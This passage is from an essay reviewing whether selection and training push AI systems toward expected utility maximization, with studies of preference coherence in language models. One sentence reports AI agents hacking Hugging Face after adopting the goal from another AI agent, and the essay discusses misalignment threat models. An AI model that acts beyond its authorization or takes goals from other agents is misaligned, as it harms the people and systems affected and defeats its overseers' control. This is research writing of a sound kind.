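which is one fifth. A win multiplies her money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Over a long series she wins about 60% of the rounds, so her money grows by a factor of about 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 per round, or 2%. This is the Kelly rule, and no other fixed share makes her money grow faster in the long run.

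Both bettors maximize expected utility, so coherence doesn't explain the difference in their fortunes. A third bettor's utility is the square root of his wealth, so he stakes 5/13 of it, or about 38%. A fourth is superstitious and stakes 15% on wet days and 25% on dry ones, although he cares only about money and the weather doesn't affect the bet. No utility function for money gives him a reason to vary his stake with the weather.

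| Bettor | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes everything | £8.3 billion | £0 |
| Square-root utility, stakes 38% | £165,000 | £111 |
| Superstitious, stakes 15% or 25% | £5,000 | £660 |
| Logarithmic utility, stakes 20% | £5,050 | £749 |

(The figures for the superstitious bettor assume equal numbers of wet and dry days, with the same share of wins on each.)

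The superstitious bettor ends up far richer than two bettors whose preferences are coherent. Blume and Easley find the same in markets, where traders who follow rational rules can lose all their wealth to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality. The bettor with logarithmic utility beats him, so selection eventually favours an expected utility maximizer if someone like her is playing. But it favours her because she stakes a fifth of her wealth, and someone who staked the same share out of habit would do just as well.

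The odds in this game never change, whereas traders in a real market move prices by buying and selling. Blume and Easley report that if traders can buy a claim on every possible event, and total wealth stays within fixed bounds, survival depends on how patient traders are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their attitudes to risk. A trader sells his claims on futures he thinks impossible to buy more claims on the futures he expects, so he is left with nothing if one he ruled out occurs.

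That result compares expected utility maximizers only with one another, so it can't show whether markets favour them over other traders. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a 2008 study by Condie that comes closer. Some of Condie's traders dislike unknown odds. They consider a range of probabilities and judge each portfolio by the least favourable of them, which expected utility theory doesn't allow. When the economy's total wealth is uncertain, these traders lose out to anyone who maximizes expected utility with correct beliefs. When it is certain, they can survive but have no effect on prices.

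Condie's result is the best support in this literature for Bales's weaker premise, but it covers only one alternative to expected utility and holds only if there is a competitor with correct beliefs.

Correct beliefs don't always help either. In an example from Blume and Easley, traders can buy only one asset. One trader correctly believes that it will double her money, while another wrongly believes that it will triple his, and so he saves more. Her share of their joint wealth falls from half at date 1 to about 2.5% at date 10. In LeBaron's (2007) simulated market, wealth moved to the investors with the best forecasting methods when all investors had logarithmic utility, but with other utility functions it moved to investors whose methods were far from the best.

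Koopmans objected in 1957 that economists who rely on natural selection to justify profit maximization should build their models on selection itself, not on the behaviour that selection produces in some circumstances. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who expects AI systems to behave in a certain way because of selection should start with what developers and customers select for.

### Offspring and shared risks

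The clearest example of favoured behaviour that violates expected utility theory comes from natural selection. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) asked which attitude to risk would spread through a population.

Suppose that individuals of one type always have two offspring, while individuals of another type have an even chance of averaging 1 or 3.6 offspring, for an overall mean of 2.3. If each individual's luck is independent of the others', the outcomes average out in a large population, and the second type multiplies by 2.3 every generation. If a shared event such as a drought determines the outcome for all of them, the second type multiplies by 1 in some generations and by 3.6 in others.

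| | Growth per generation | Descendants per ancestor after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Two offspring for certain | 2 | 1,024 |
| Gamble, separate draws | 2.3 | about 4,143 |
| Gamble, one shared draw | √(1 × 3.6), about 1.90 | about 605, with five good generations and five bad |

If every risk were drawn separately for each individual, natural selection would favour maximizing the expected number of offspring. If every risk were a single draw shared by everyone, it would favour maximizing the expected logarithm of that number. Both are forms of expected utility maximization. But when individuals face both kinds of risk, selection favours those who take the gamble when draws are separate and refuse it when the draw is shared. Each individual's chances are the same in both cases, so no utility function over an individual's own offspring fits these choices.

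Robson points out that selection can even favour a gamble whose prizes are all smaller. Suppose the shared gamble now gives an even chance of 1.1 or 3.7, which is better for the individual than an even chance of 1 or 3.6. A type that takes the shared gamble grows by a factor of only √(1.1 × 3.7), or about 2.02, per generation. A type that takes the poorer gamble with separate draws still grows by a factor of 2.3, so selection favours a choice that Buchak's agent would never make.

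We can make the behaviour fit expected utility again by describing the outcomes differently. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) discusses a 2001 model by Curry in which the winning type maximizes its offspring relative to everyone else's. Having 3.6 offspring is then worth less when the whole population has 3.6. As with the polite guest and his cake, whether the behaviour satisfies the axioms depends on what counts as an outcome.

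Biologically minded economists still disagree about how general the effect is. Robatto and Szentes (2013) showed that it disappears if a population grows continuously and birth and death rates don't depend on age. In *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019), Robson and Samuelson found that a difference between shared and separate risks returns if individuals have to reach a certain age before they reproduce. In experiments, Oprea and Robalino (2024) found that people treat the two kinds of risk differently, even if they share the risk only with the others in the laboratory.

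The distinction between shared and separate risks could matter for AI because developers run many copies of the same model. A few failures barely affect average performance if the copies make different mistakes, but a flaw they all share could make them fail together and lead the developer to withdraw every copy. Selection could then favour models that are more cautious about shared risks than separate ones, even when the chances of failure for each copy are the same.

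Ely and Szentes (2024) model selection among AI systems directly in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. In their economy, machines make both consumer goods and new machines, and each machine's software determines how it divides its output between the two. New machines run the same software, apart from occasional small copying errors. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, machines that make too many new machines sell for less, and firms use fewer of them. But if buyers have a slightly unreliable signal of what the software does, the only stable outcome is an economy that produces only machines and no consumer goods, because a small copying error increases the rate at which machines reproduce much more than it affects their price.

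The machines in this model divide their output by a fixed number and never choose between gambles, so the model doesn't test whether they would satisfy the independence axiom. It illustrates that selection can determine what a system promotes without making the system more coherent.

### What training rewards

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. A policy π specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. Training tries to find a policy with a high value of

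J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the situations that the developer supplies and over chance.

If the discounted total reward is taken as the utility, its expected value is an expected utility. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) treats AI agents as expected utility maximizers because they look for policies with the highest expected reward. In the paper, these agents play games against simulated people who follow a version of prospect theory.

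But J is a measure that the developer applies to policies. To conclude that the trained system maximizes expected utility, we also have to assume that training finds a policy close to the best one, and that the system behaves the same way outside training.

If those assumptions hold, the developer's choice of reward determines the utility function. Suppose she trains a system on the ten-round betting game and uses its final wealth as the reward. Staking everything yields £619 on average and staking a fifth yields £148, so the best policy is to stake everything, even though this would almost certainly lead to ruin in a long series of bets. If she uses the logarithm of final wealth instead, the best policy is to stake a fifth. With the first reward, the system still might not learn to stake everything, because only about six in a thousand games played that way end with any money.

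Some methods also violate the axioms by design. A common one makes the system occasionally act at random to discover better actions. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that a set of axioms for rational learners, published by Sunehag and Hutter in 2015, excludes algorithms that explore this way. The supposed maximizers in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* also act at random, 30% of the time early in training and 1% at the end. They also choose at random when their two best actions differ in value by less than 0.1, so if those actions are worth 1 and 0.95, they pick the worse one almost half the time.

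Choices made to experiment lose little, and a learner that never made them would probably do worse. They are a reason to expect selection and training to produce approximate maximizers at best, as Bales does.

Developers often base the reward for language models on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to score answers to fit the comparisons, and the model trains on the scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives designers a theoretical justification for constructing such a reward function. The book adds that the theorem's assumptions are doubtful here, because people's preferences drift and depend on how the options look on the screen.

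If the people comparing answers disagreed like the three directors, a majority would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scoring network can't reproduce that cycle because it gives each answer a single number, so the model trains on a target that is more consistent than the people who supplied the comparisons. This somewhat supports the forecast, at least for transitivity and for the kinds of answer that training covers.

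### Preferences that training leaves open

J includes only situations that come up in training. Two policies that act the same way in all of those situations get the same score, even if they would act differently elsewhere. Yudkowsky is right that training will tend to penalize a system for going in circles, if it does so during training and this lowers its reward. A cycle among options it never meets in training has no effect on its score.

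Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined what agents prefer in such situations. They trained neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and each earlier move earned a reward of −0.1. An agent therefore scored 0.6 if it took five moves and 0.2 if it took nine, so training favoured short routes.

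Each of the 108 agents in the main analysis trained on one goal object, or on one and then another, and never had to choose between two. Brown and Young then tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. For each pair, they ran every agent through 100 mazes containing both objects and counted how often it reached each one first.

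Brown and Young call an agent's preferences coherent if one score per object predicts how often it picks each. The probability of choosing A over B has to be

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the agent should choose A 88% of the time. If B's score is also 2 higher than C's, it should choose A over C 98% of the time. This is a version of transitivity for agents whose choices vary.

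They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of these pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

The agents' preferences were therefore much more orderly than training required. Training can't have produced this order by removing violations that lost reward, because these agents had never lost reward through a cycle among objects. It seems more likely that each network responded to how closely an object resembled its training goals. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent that in effect gives every object one number for resemblance will have transitive preferences even if it has never been penalized for cycles.

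This result gives the forecast some support. The wrong predictions may come from near-ties, chance or real cycles, and the overall figure doesn't distinguish them. The agents chose between objects rather than gambles, so the experiment didn't test independence or continuity.

The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents trained on two goals in turn remained attracted to features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. If the goals shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably. Someone who knew only an agent's latest reward and assumed the agent was maximizing it would often have mispredicted its choices.

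More general agents can take on goals after training. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that when AI agents hacked the site Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of them had adopted the goal of doing so from another AI agent, not a person. A utility function fitted to such an agent's behaviour before it adopted the goal would poorly predict its behaviour afterwards. One could let the utilities depend on every message the agent receives, but a function that flexible would fit almost any behaviour.

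### The best program for a limited machine

Bales's point about computing time has a precise form. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging whole programs instead of single choices. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine has a higher expected utility in the environments it will face:

best program = the l that maximizes V(l, M, E),

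where M is the machine, E is the set of environments, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in E. V takes account of the time that l spends thinking.

The best program by this standard need not make choices that satisfy the axioms. Suppose a program for a delivery firm works through a long list of routes. Each route is worth between 0 and 100 points to the customer, with every value equally likely, and examining one uses 2 points' worth of computing. Once the program has found a route worth 80, the expected gain from examining one more is (100 − 80)²/200 = 2 points, which equals the value of the computing used. So the best program stops at the first route worth 80 or more.

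If only two routes on the list reach 80, one worth 85 and the other 95, the program takes whichever comes first. Anyone who saw only the routes it chose would say that its preferences reverse when the two routes switch places. Its designer would be wrong to make it examine every route, because the extra computation would outweigh the gain from finding better ones.

Here the designer maximizes expected utility in choosing the program, but the program's choices between routes violate the theory. The violation disappears if we count the computation used as part of each outcome, but an observer would then need to know how the program searches to predict which route it takes.

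The violations shrink when the penalty for computing is smaller. If examining a route lowers the score by 0.02 points instead of 2, the best program stops only at a route worth 98 or more, and it will never take the 85 when the 95 is on the list. This supports the idea that more powerful systems come closer to satisfying the axioms on a given task. But their developers are unlikely to keep them on the same task. They may use the extra computing for longer lists or more details of each route, and the penalty for examining a route could grow again.

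Researchers have also found a standard of coherent belief that a limited machine can meet. Levine describes logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as prices at which traders can buy and sell. The prices must prevent any trader who risks a limited sum and can do only a feasible amount of computing from making unlimited profits.

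This standard allows some mistakes, such as thinking a claim less likely than the claim and a lemma together, as Yudkowsky's agent did. A trader may profit from such mistakes for a while, but not without limit. The standard applies only to beliefs, so an agent could meet it and still have cyclic preferences or the attitude to risk that Buchak describes.

### Longer and more varied tasks

The case for convergence is strongest for systems trained on long tasks. Suppose an inconsistency wastes 1% of an agent's remaining budget at every step. After ten steps, the agent still has about 90% of its budget, and developers might not notice the loss. After 500 steps, it has less than 1%. If the reward depends on what the agent achieves with its budget, training on the longer task will penalize the inconsistency much more heavily.

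Robson and Robalino suggest another reason variety helps when they ask why evolution would give animals anything like a utility function. If the best place to find food stayed the same for thousands of generations, natural selection could build in an instinct to go there. If the best place changes too quickly for that, an animal does better with a built-in desire for food and the ability to learn where to find it.

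Training may work similarly. An agent that always trained in the same maze could memorize the turns. Brown and Young used a new maze every time, so their agents had to learn to head for the object. An agent that faces many kinds of tasks is less able to rely on fixed habits and has more use for goals it can pursue by whatever means are available.

An agent can have goals without satisfying the axioms, though. The process that Robson and Robalino describe produced people, and many people choose Gambles 1 and 4. Brown and Young's experiment can't settle whether more demanding training would make preferences more consistent, because their mazes were all the same size and each stage of training had a single goal.

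Whether training produces systems that satisfy independence depends a good deal on whether the varied tasks include gambles. Average reward satisfies the axiom, because if two options get the same additional chance of the same reward, the one with the higher average still has it. A system trained on enough gambles with known odds would therefore learn to rank gambles by their average reward, at least if they resembled those in training. Language models start such training with existing habits, because they first learn from text written by people, including people who prefer Gambles 1 and 4.

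## Tests of consistency in language models, 2025 and 2026

If capable AI systems will come to maximize expected utility, more capable language models should already violate the axioms less often than less capable ones. Since early 2025, researchers have tested this by giving language models thousands of choices and checking whether their answers are consistent.

These researchers use the word "coherent" for at least four different things.

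- Few cycles: the model rarely prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
- Good fit: a utility function fitted to some of the model's choices predicts its other choices.
- Independence: the model's choices between gambles obey the independence axiom.
- Action: what the model does on other tasks matches the preferences it states.

The forecast requires a model's choices to be free of cycles and to obey independence, both in its actions and in its answers to a questionnaire. A good fit to a utility function is little evidence for the forecast on its own, because any complete ranking of a list of outcomes without cycles fits some utility function. Buchak's agent also has a utility function, but it doesn't maximize expected utility.

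### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues claimed that language models have coherent preferences and that these become more coherent as models grow. Most of the later studies respond to this claim. Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the reader receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source and five proprietary, which of two states they would prefer, and allowed only A or B as a reply. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers to cancel out any habit of picking whichever option came first.

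To measure how often preferences form cycles, Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and had models compare each pair. The three comparisons can be answered in eight ways, two of which form a cycle, so a model answering at random would produce one a quarter of the time. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. It fell steeply as scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU does not test the axioms, so this measure of capability did not depend on how consistent a model's preferences were.

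They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks X over Y is then

Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. If a parrot has an average utility of 1.0, a goldfish has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18, the formula gives Φ(0.6/0.6), and the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such a function predicted its choices.

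Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models are more decisive, and they treat this as a sign of completeness. But the completeness axiom doesn't require decisiveness, since it allows indifference. The models also had to answer A or B, so they couldn't report a preferential gap like the foundation director's between her two programmes. The study therefore leaves completeness more or less untested.

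### Changing one quantity

A model's ranking of 500 fixed statements might not extend to slightly different statements. For example, a model that prefers protecting 100 hectares of forest to receiving a parrot should also prefer protecting 200 hectares to receiving the parrot. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) looked for failures of this kind.

Claude Opus 4.6 turned statements from Mazeika's list into ladders of seven versions, ordered from least to most attractive, with the original in the middle. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained. Each of 16 model configurations then chose between every version and 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and outside statement, the seven versions' win rates form a curve, which passes if it never falls as the versions become more attractive. On average across the configurations,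 59.5% of the curves passed.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, improved results at every size of GPT-5.4 but worsened them for GLM-4.5. Larger models didn't reliably do better. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small ones more consistent.

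When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so they had not misread the ladders. A model might therefore prefer 200 hectares to 100, 100 hectares to the parrot, and the parrot to 200 hectares. Random sets of three unrelated statements would hardly ever reveal this cycle.

The pass rate is an awkward measure because a flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the quantity would score 100%. Opus 4.6's win rates hardly rose along the ladders, and with reasoning on it had the highest share of passing curves but the lowest share with a statistically clear upward trend (58.0%). Its preferences in most comparisons may have been too strong for any version of a statement to change, or it may have taken little account of the quantity.

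A curve fails if it has even one tiny dip. The base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained just to predict text, had a pass rate of only 10.1%, even though a steadily rising curve fitted its win rates about as closely as it fitted Opus's. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on the exact order of the models. The lack of improvement from GPT-5.4 Mini to the full GPT-5.4 is more robust, because it also appears on the measure that tolerates small dips.

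### Pooled answers and several rankings

Mazeika and colleagues merged the answers to the two orders of each question, but Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, analysed them separately. They showed GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, all without reasoning, pairs of short descriptions in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. With six levels of severity and two orders, each model faced 12 sets of choices among seven principles. Instead of repeating each question, Wasson and colleagues recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

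The model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Only eight sets passed when the model also had to give each of those answers a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now had perfectly transitive rankings. These rankings were very similar across the four models, but they matched none of the original sets.

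Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options helps show what it favours apart from any habit of picking the first one. But in use, a model sees its options in only one order, and the forecast is about what it chooses then. A low rate of preference cycles in averaged answers is therefore weaker evidence for the forecast than it first appears.

The two studies' results are closer than they appear. Seven principles contain 35 sets of three, and a group of seven fails if even one of those sets is cyclic. If 1.5% of the sets of three were cyclic, independently of one another, about 40% of the groups of seven would contain at least one cycle. Real cycles probably cluster (Llama 4's averaged answers contained 11), so the true rate may well be higher than 1.5%, but it is still far below the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each comparison.

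A model that gives inconsistent answers might have one ranking and make random errors, or it might have several rankings and switch between them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these explanations using seven open-weight models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities and the longer-lived of two isotopes. Each category had 50 items, and the models compared every pair within it.

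Suppose a model has one ranking and its slips are equally likely to affect any item. If it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. Chawla and colleagues found that the models broke this rule more than slips could explain, even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

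A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of about five equally weighted rankings. Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one, though its choices about jokes took about three. On this account, cycles arise as they did on the company board, where majority votes formed a cycle even though each of the three directors had a consistent ranking.

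The test doesn't quite rule out Mazeika's formula, in which some outcomes can be noisier than others. If A is slightly better than B on average but varies far more, a model with a single ranking could pick B over C almost every time and A over C only 64% of the time. Those choices would break the rule without forming a cycle. However, the formula can't account for a cycle in a model's usual choices, like the one involving the athlete.

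Some of the inconsistency concerns facts rather than values. Cities have one true order by population, yet no single ranking fit the answers that four of the seven models gave about it. These models may have relied on different, imperfectly recalled facts in different comparisons. Better knowledge should remove cycles of this kind, so more capable models could have fewer cycles without having more consistent values.

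### Gambles

A model could pass all of these tests and still violate expected utility, as Savage's choices at lunch did, because none of the tests involves a gamble. Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles separately. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap was smaller in larger models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was close to a weighted average of the utilities of the possible candidates winning.

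This is the study's most direct support for the forecast. But a small average gap doesn't establish that a model satisfies the independence axiom, since the violations that matter can be small. A difference of a tenth in the value of one gamble is enough to make Buchak's agent violate the axiom.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms, including independence. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. The summary score pools the axioms, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from independence. Some questions also gave the model a clear goal. Consistent answers to those questions show that the model can work out what serves a given goal, which is different from having consistent preferences without being given one.

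Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, switched sharply from the safe option to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff became larger. It treated stated probabilities almost at face value, and its utility for money was close to a straight line. A chooser with these traits would take Gamble 2 over Gamble 1 (average winnings of $695,000 against $500,000) and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 ($250,000 against $55,000). These choices satisfy independence, which many people violate when given the same gambles.

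When the prompt asked the model to simulate fear, it almost stopped gambling, whatever the odds. If the model was maximizing something both with and without this instruction, a few words were enough to change what it maximized.

Qwen3 also usually preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unspecified chance. This alone is compatible with expected utility, because a maximizer might suspect that the unknown chance is below 50%. Showing a violation would require swapping the winning and losing draws and finding that the model still preferred the known chance. Condie's traders, who lost out in uncertain markets, disliked unknown odds in this stronger sense.

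Maximizing expected utility also requires consistent probabilities. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely, and puts her chance of being late at 40% in the rain and 10% otherwise, should put it at 25% overall. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a test of this rule on seven frontier models. Their consistency varied about 4.5-fold, and persistent errors were unrelated to how long the models reasoned. Reasoning seems to help models choose between options with stated odds more than it helps them keep their own estimates consistent.

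### Investments and delays

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investments. One might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer at once with a single label. Their choices were transitive or very nearly so, and they rejected investments that were plainly worse. All twelve were averse to risk, some more than others.

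The models did worst when only the presentation changed. An option's position on the list could affect the value a model gave it, so two identical investments might be valued differently. Adding a third investment that was worse in every respect could change how strongly a model favoured one of the other two. This violates the condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom, a condition about mixing two gambles with a third.

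The study also defines other terms in its own way. It uses "completeness" to mean that the model replies with one of the labels offered, and "continuity" to mean that the model's choices shift smoothly as returns and risks change.

To measure strength of preference, Buchanan and Foster used the scores that a language model computes for each possible reply. At the standard setting, the chance of reply i is

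exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_j),

and they read the scores u as utilities. For any one question this is always possible, much as Shah could find a utility function for any behaviour. What can fail is that the scores stay the same when the same options appear in another order.

Buchanan and Foster found that a model's ranking of options was fairly stable but the strength of its preferences was not, and that the difference showed only when options were close. To illustrate, suppose that being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's score. The model then picks the first of two identical options 62% of the time. An option better by 3 wins 97% of the time when listed first and 92% when listed second, so the order hardly matters. An option better by only 0.2 wins 67% of the time when listed first and 43% when listed second. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal investments loses very little, so neither a developer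 nor a self-correcting system would have much reason to remove such mistakes.

Mazeika and colleagues' result on delayed payments fits the forecast less well. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum after up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The curve fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

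An agent that divides a sum by 1 + 0.1n when the sum is n months away prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which it values at $982. If both sums are a year further off, it values them at $455 and $470, so it plans to wait for the larger one, but it changes its mind when the year is up. A dealer could charge it once for the plan and again for the change. None of the four axioms concerns time, but capable systems are supposed to eliminate this kind of waste, and in the models Mazeika and colleagues tested it seems to grow with scale. However, they asked the models to choose only from the present, and a model that faced the choice again a year later might keep to its plan.

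### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

A stated preference is more useful to a forecaster if the model also acts on it. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. But the answers were still stated preferences, so this test did not measure whether models act on them.

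In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, would work for what they said they preferred. They first fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each of four areas. Three areas concerned whose lives to save, comparing religions, nationalities or animal species, and the fourth concerned government policies. The 28 resulting functions predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

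The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They were told that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each model did each task in two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

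| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges chose the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. In Zhou and Ackerman's results, the high-ranked outcome produced reliably better work in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a plea for effort did so in 25.

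The other rows of the table help rule out some simple explanations. The models wrote better when asked to, so they had room to improve. The promise of a harmful outcome made their work worse, so they did not ignore the sponsor altogether. Their work was no better when they were offered a preferred outcome than when they were offered nothing. This also counts against the explanation that rank makes no difference because models try equally hard to save lives of any nationality.

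An expected utility maximizer could still behave this way if it didn't believe the sponsor existed. The results with harmful outcomes are only weak evidence that the models believed it did, because developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and the mention of harm alone might have been enough to affect their behavior. A test with real consequences that the model could verify would be more convincing. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

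A utility function that predicts 94% of a model's answers in one setting may be no help in predicting how hard the model works in another. Anyone who uses these utilities to forecast what the models will do as agents is assuming a connection that Zhou and Ackerman looked for and did not find.

### The conjecture that intelligence brings incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which is almost the opposite of the forecast. He pointed out that people are the most intelligent animals but are also a "hot mess" of conflicting aims.

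He tested this by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, animals, people and organisations. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, which he explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for an entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and machines, those that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

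Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the survey measured opinions and that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. People may understand the purposes of a sea anemone better than those of a crow, and so judge the crow less coherent than it is. He also acknowledged that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as Omohundro expects. In *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Jakub replied that the danger from a system depends more on its influence over its surroundings than on its coherence.

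Sohl-Dickstein and others followed this up with experiments. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that a model makes consistently, and variance is the error that comes from answers differing between attempts. The measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that is variance. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks ranged from science questions to repairing software.

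Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence. A larger reasoning budget also reduced it slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so the rise with length seems to come from the problems and attempts on which a model happens to run long.

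Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when variance falls. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with 0.05 for each has an incoherence of 50%, although its variance is half as large. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent.

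The measure also has little to do with the axioms. An expected utility maximizer that cannot tell which of four answers is right may pick one at random each time, which produces high variance but violates no axiom. A system that reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no variance, but it violates transitivity. The results of Hägele and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the forecast about expected utility. They bear more on how faithfully a system would pursue a goal through a long task, where small random errors add up unless something corrects them.

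### Where the consistency might come from

Language models' early training on human text could explain much of both the consistency and the inconsistency in their preferences. Most people's preferences among familiar things are transitive, so a model that imitates them will rarely produce cycles, and larger models imitate better. Textbooks recommend the gamble with the higher expected value, so a model that writes out its reasoning may simply be following them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason.

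Imitation of people would explain many of the violations equally well, since people discount the future hyperbolically and disagree about religion. In Ajayi's study, models with reasoning on passed 89% of the curves about life and species, 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Chawla and colleagues likewise suggest that a model trained on millions of authors may have absorbed several sets of values.

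How far these results can be extrapolated depends on whether models become consistent by imitating people. If they do, their consistency should level off at about that of their training text, or of its most careful authors, and they should keep whatever violations those authors share. If they become consistent because violations lose them reward in training, they could become much more consistent than that on tasks like those they trained on. One could separate these explanations by testing whether further training removes common human violations that lose reward but leaves those that don't. None of these studies did that.

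Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes how to do this with small models by asking a model for its own probabilities, working out which action has the highest expected utility given those probabilities, and training the model to take that action. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to show whatever attitude to risk they chose, and it matched their targets closely. Results like these make the forecast more plausible for systems whose developers want expected utility maximizers, but they give no reason to expect the same of systems whose developers want something else.

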